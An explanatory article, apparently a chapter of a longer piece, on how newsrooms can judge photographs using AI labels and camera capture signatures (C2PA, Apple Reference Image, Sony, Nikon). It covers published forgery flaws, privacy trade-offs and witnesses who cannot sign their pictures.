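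People also use AI labels to judge whether a claim is true, although the labels only indicate how an image was made. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge true and false claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But in the groups that saw labels, people believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images and fewer of the true claims that came with AI images. Their overall ability to tell true from false fell slightly. The same mistake would make people more likely to believe a post that passes off an old flood photograph as yesterday's, since the photograph is real and no honest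 system would label it as AI.

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns of a different problem. If credentials become common, people may grow sceptical of anything without one, including footage of human rights abuses from witnesses who had no signing tool. In the table's well-signed scenario, 878 genuine photographs would still have no credential, and their owners would need another way to prove they were real.

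## Signing real photographs instead of labelling generated ones

Suppose one of the flood pictures in the newsroom's inbox comes from a photographer whose camera signs each photograph as it is taken, so that others can later check where it came from. This is called capture authentication. The photographer wants to keep the signature because it is a defence against anyone who calls the picture fake. The method also needs no help from the makers of image generators. The editor is now looking for evidence that a picture is real, so the home-made bridge picture does not need a label identifying it as generated.

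Around New Year 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicted that platforms would get worse at spotting AI content as it improved, and that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He suggested that camera makers sign images at capture. That would move much of the work from platforms to camera makers, which would suit Instagram, since it did poorly in Indicator's audit. But people with no such interest hold the same view. A commentary published by Poynter, a journalism institute, urges companies to label what is real instead of trying to label AI.

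The idea of signing real photographs is older than today's image generators. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partner, the Guardian Project, began building capture tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. The two groups wanted an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera.

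A camera signature can help an editor even if few cameras sign, but a missing credential means little until nearly all of them do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an editor thinks a picture equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that 2% of genuine photographs and 0.1% of fakes arrive with a valid camera signature. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that the picture is genuine by 0.02/0.001, or 20, raising the probability from 50% to about 95%.

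In general the factor is s/f, where s is the share of genuine photographs with a valid camera signature and f is the share of fakes with one. If f reached 2%, matching s, the signature would be worthless as evidence. If f reached 10%, a signed picture would have only a 17% chance of being genuine. So while few honest photographers sign, even a modest number of forged signatures can make a signature much weaker evidence that a picture is genuine.

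### Which cameras sign

Stout surveys the camera makers as of 2 December 2026 in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The table combines that survey with the companies' own announcements.

| Maker | Devices | Who can sign | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | Everyone, automatically | C2PA |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Anyone who switches on a special mode | Apple's own |
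| Sony | Ten Alpha and FX cameras | Anyone who buys a licence | C2PA |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | News organisations, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | C2PA |
| Leica | Several cameras | Owners of those cameras | C2PA |
| Nikon | Z6 III | Nobody while the service is suspended | C2PA |

Google comes closest to signing photos by default. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe the Pixel 10 range as the first to build Content Credentials into every photo from its camera app. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google's Messages app on Android now displays credentials for supported files, but does not show whether a picture is real or fake.

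Dedicated cameras are further behind. Canon began offering its system to news organisations in May (Canon, 2026). Sony had worked with news organisations since 2023 and opened its system to individual photographers this December, for $24.99 a year. Fujifilm and Panasonic back the standard but have released nothing that uses it. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* observes that adoption is concentrated in expensive equipment.

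Stripping metadata does less harm to camera signatures than to AI labels, because the photographer still has the signed original and can send it straight to a newsroom. A Sony camera owner can also upload the picture to Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution, get a report on how it was made, and post a link to the report beside the picture.

Apple's Reference Image system, which arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, does not build on C2PA. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach metadata after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes the design as moving trust away from C2PA. A newsroom that already checks Content Credentials may therefore need a second tool for iPhone pictures.

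Each image sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When the photographer turns on reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its firmware from changing any pixels, and it signs the raw data before passing them to the rest of the phone. A separate security chip signs the few details that don't come from the sensor, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

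If the photographer later wants to show the picture to others, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and add a signature that is the same for all Reference Images. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the picture while this happens.

Apple also dates photographs more strictly than usual. An ordinary time-stamp shows only that a photograph existed by a certain date, so an old photograph can receive a new stamp. The iPhone collects a time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the negative. It requests another after the photograph. The two tokens show that the photographer took the picture between those times, which would expose an old flood photograph posted as yesterday's.

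### Whether the camera can be trusted

This approach depends on cameras signing only what they photograph, which Nikon's Z6 III failed to do. A firmware update on 27 August 2025 gave the camera the ability to sign, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a fault in one of its shooting modes. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) shows a picture with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" that the camera had signed and that passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. Horshack had not broken the cryptography, so the signature was genuine even though the statement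 it protected was false.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Sources disagree about when it revoked them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the white paper by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and elsewhere, puts the revocation in November 2025. September is more likely, because by 22 September PetaPixel had reported that Horshack's images failed validation whenever someone made the software check for revocation. The white paper, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a validator accepting the certificate "over six months later", which fits September but not November.

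The revocation had little effect because validators did not check for it by default. Horshack, who said Nikon had done everything it could, asked the developers of a C2PA checking tool to change the default. Months later, the white paper's researchers found that Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid and another validator showed it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

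C2PA made the check optional partly for privacy, since asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. Another reason is that manifests can be validated indefinitely even if the signer's certificate is later revoked, according to C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0 of the standard. That makes sense for a photograph signed in 2025 if a thief steals the key in 2026, but it doesn't help with the Z6 III, which had the fault from the day it began signing. The white paper recommends mandatory checks using downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal less about the viewer than querying each certificate.

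Nikon has yet to bring the service back. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for overexposed pictures and faulty autofocus among the changes in the October 2026 firmware for the Z6 III, but nothing about C2PA.

The white paper also found faults that are not limited to one manufacturer. Its researchers, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, changed the location recorded in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. Google had left the location outside the signed part of the file, which the standard allows so that photographers can remove such details later. The researchers could also replace time-stamps undetected. A signed file from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but no longer did a year later, although nobody had changed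 it.

The researchers say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, include some of the changes they suggested, but that version 2.4, published in April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. They also criticise the conformance program for certifying products based largely on the makers' own claims, without examining source code.

Google's camera app is certified at the higher of C2PA's two assurance levels, which is why the security researcher David Buchanan targeted it. In August 2026 Buchanan published *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* with an AI-generated picture that validators accept as an unedited photograph from a Pixel. YouTube also wrongly described one of Buchanan's test videos as "captured with a camera". An attacker who controls the phone's operating system can have its security chip sign any file, even though the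 key never leaves the chip.

Buchanan says the relevant companies had at least 90 days' notice. Google apparently removed the label from the test video on the day of publication, but this didn't prevent further forgeries. Google regularly patches software faults, but Buchanan argues that it can't realistically repair the hardware weaknesses in phones people already own, although one Samsung model did resist the attack after an update.

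In October, Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) presented a signed image of winning lottery numbers with a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamping service had worked correctly. The trick was possible because the standard allows parts of a file to be unsigned, which also let the white paper's researchers give a photograph a false location.

Most people who post a fake will not break into a phone first, so signatures are useful against them. But one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for any number of customers, and those with the most to gain from a convincing fake would be the most willing to pay. So f, as defined above, may be tiny for holiday snaps and much larger for pictures that could affect a war or an election, and an editor shouldn't use the same value for both.

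Signing inside the sensor prevents someone who takes over the phone's software from substituting another picture before the signature. Researchers at ETH Zurich proposed such a chip in March 2026, as PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) reported, and Apple now sells one. Apple also uses an AI model to check the raw data for the physical characteristics of its sensors. If one camera's pictures drift too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke all of that camera's pictures. These defences may still not be foolproof. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan predicted that the company's control of both hardware and software would push attackers towards simply photographing screens.

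### What a genuine capture shows

The maker of the home-made bridge picture could display it on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The sensor would record real light, and the camera would produce a valid signature without anyone tampering with any software.

Sony's cameras partly address this problem by recording depth information at the moment of exposure, which can show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen or print. According to Stout, the system may be unable to tell the difference in some conditions. An editor would then know that the photograph came from a Sony camera, but not whether it shows a real scene or another picture.

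Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialist capture apps have done so for some time. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection. Until Apple explains what it checks, a Reference Image is strong evidence of what reached the sensor but weaker evidence that the scene it shows was really in front of the camera.

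A depth check can't detect a staged scene either, because actors and scale models are also three-dimensional. Sony says that its service "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". Framing and captions can mislead too. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* stresses that someone can edit authentic, signed footage selectively or present it without its context. Even a reliable capture time doesn't reveal that a photograph of yesterday's march leaves out the people throwing stones, or shows only them.

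Still, capture authentication makes deception more laborious. Anyone with an open model can generate a hundred images of a bridge collapse in an afternoon, varying the angle and weather. Staging even one for a camera with a working depth check takes props, space and probably accomplices. This helps newsrooms, provided editors treat the signature as evidence only about the camera and still verify the event.

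### People who cannot sign, or dare not

A signature can also endanger the person who took the picture. Nikon's manual entry *New Setup Menu Item* says that the camera can record the equipment used, the date and time, and the photographer. A news agency wants all of that on its pictures, but someone filming soldiers at a checkpoint may not. Photographers may also not know how widely their details are shared, because, according to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA products automatically generate many kinds of metadata, including geographic data, in a form that any system supporting the standard can read and exchange.

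Supporters reply that a signature can show a photograph came from a camera without identifying the camera's owner. Google gives every Pixel photograph a separate certificate, so nobody can use the certificates to link two pictures to each other or to a person. Apple's complaint that C2PA can tie an image to a particular device or individual therefore applies to some products but not to the Pixel. Gregory has wanted to separate trust from identity for years and credits Apple with doing so too, since every Reference Image carries the same signature.

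Developers quoted by InfoQ point out that Apple's guarantee of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. This concern has some merit, because if Apple can revoke every picture from one faulty sensor, some part of its system must be able to connect those pictures, even if outsiders cannot. Privacy and security also conflict in the C2PA designs. Revocation checks are optional and the location field is unsigned partly to protect people's privacy, and both choices left openings for forgers.

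Some people have no signing camera. Most witnesses to a flood or a police shooting will use whatever phone they have with them, and few own an iPhone 18 Pro. Those who do must have turned on the reference mode beforehand, which is unlikely when something happens suddenly. If editors and courts come to expect a signature, they will most readily believe professionals and people with new phones.

California's requirement for device makers should narrow this gap from 2028, but only as people replace their old devices. Goedecke's near-universal signing is even further off. Until then, an editor can count a signature in a photograph's favour without counting a missing one against it, and can check both signed and unsigned photographs against other witnesses, weather records and the shape of the actual bridge.
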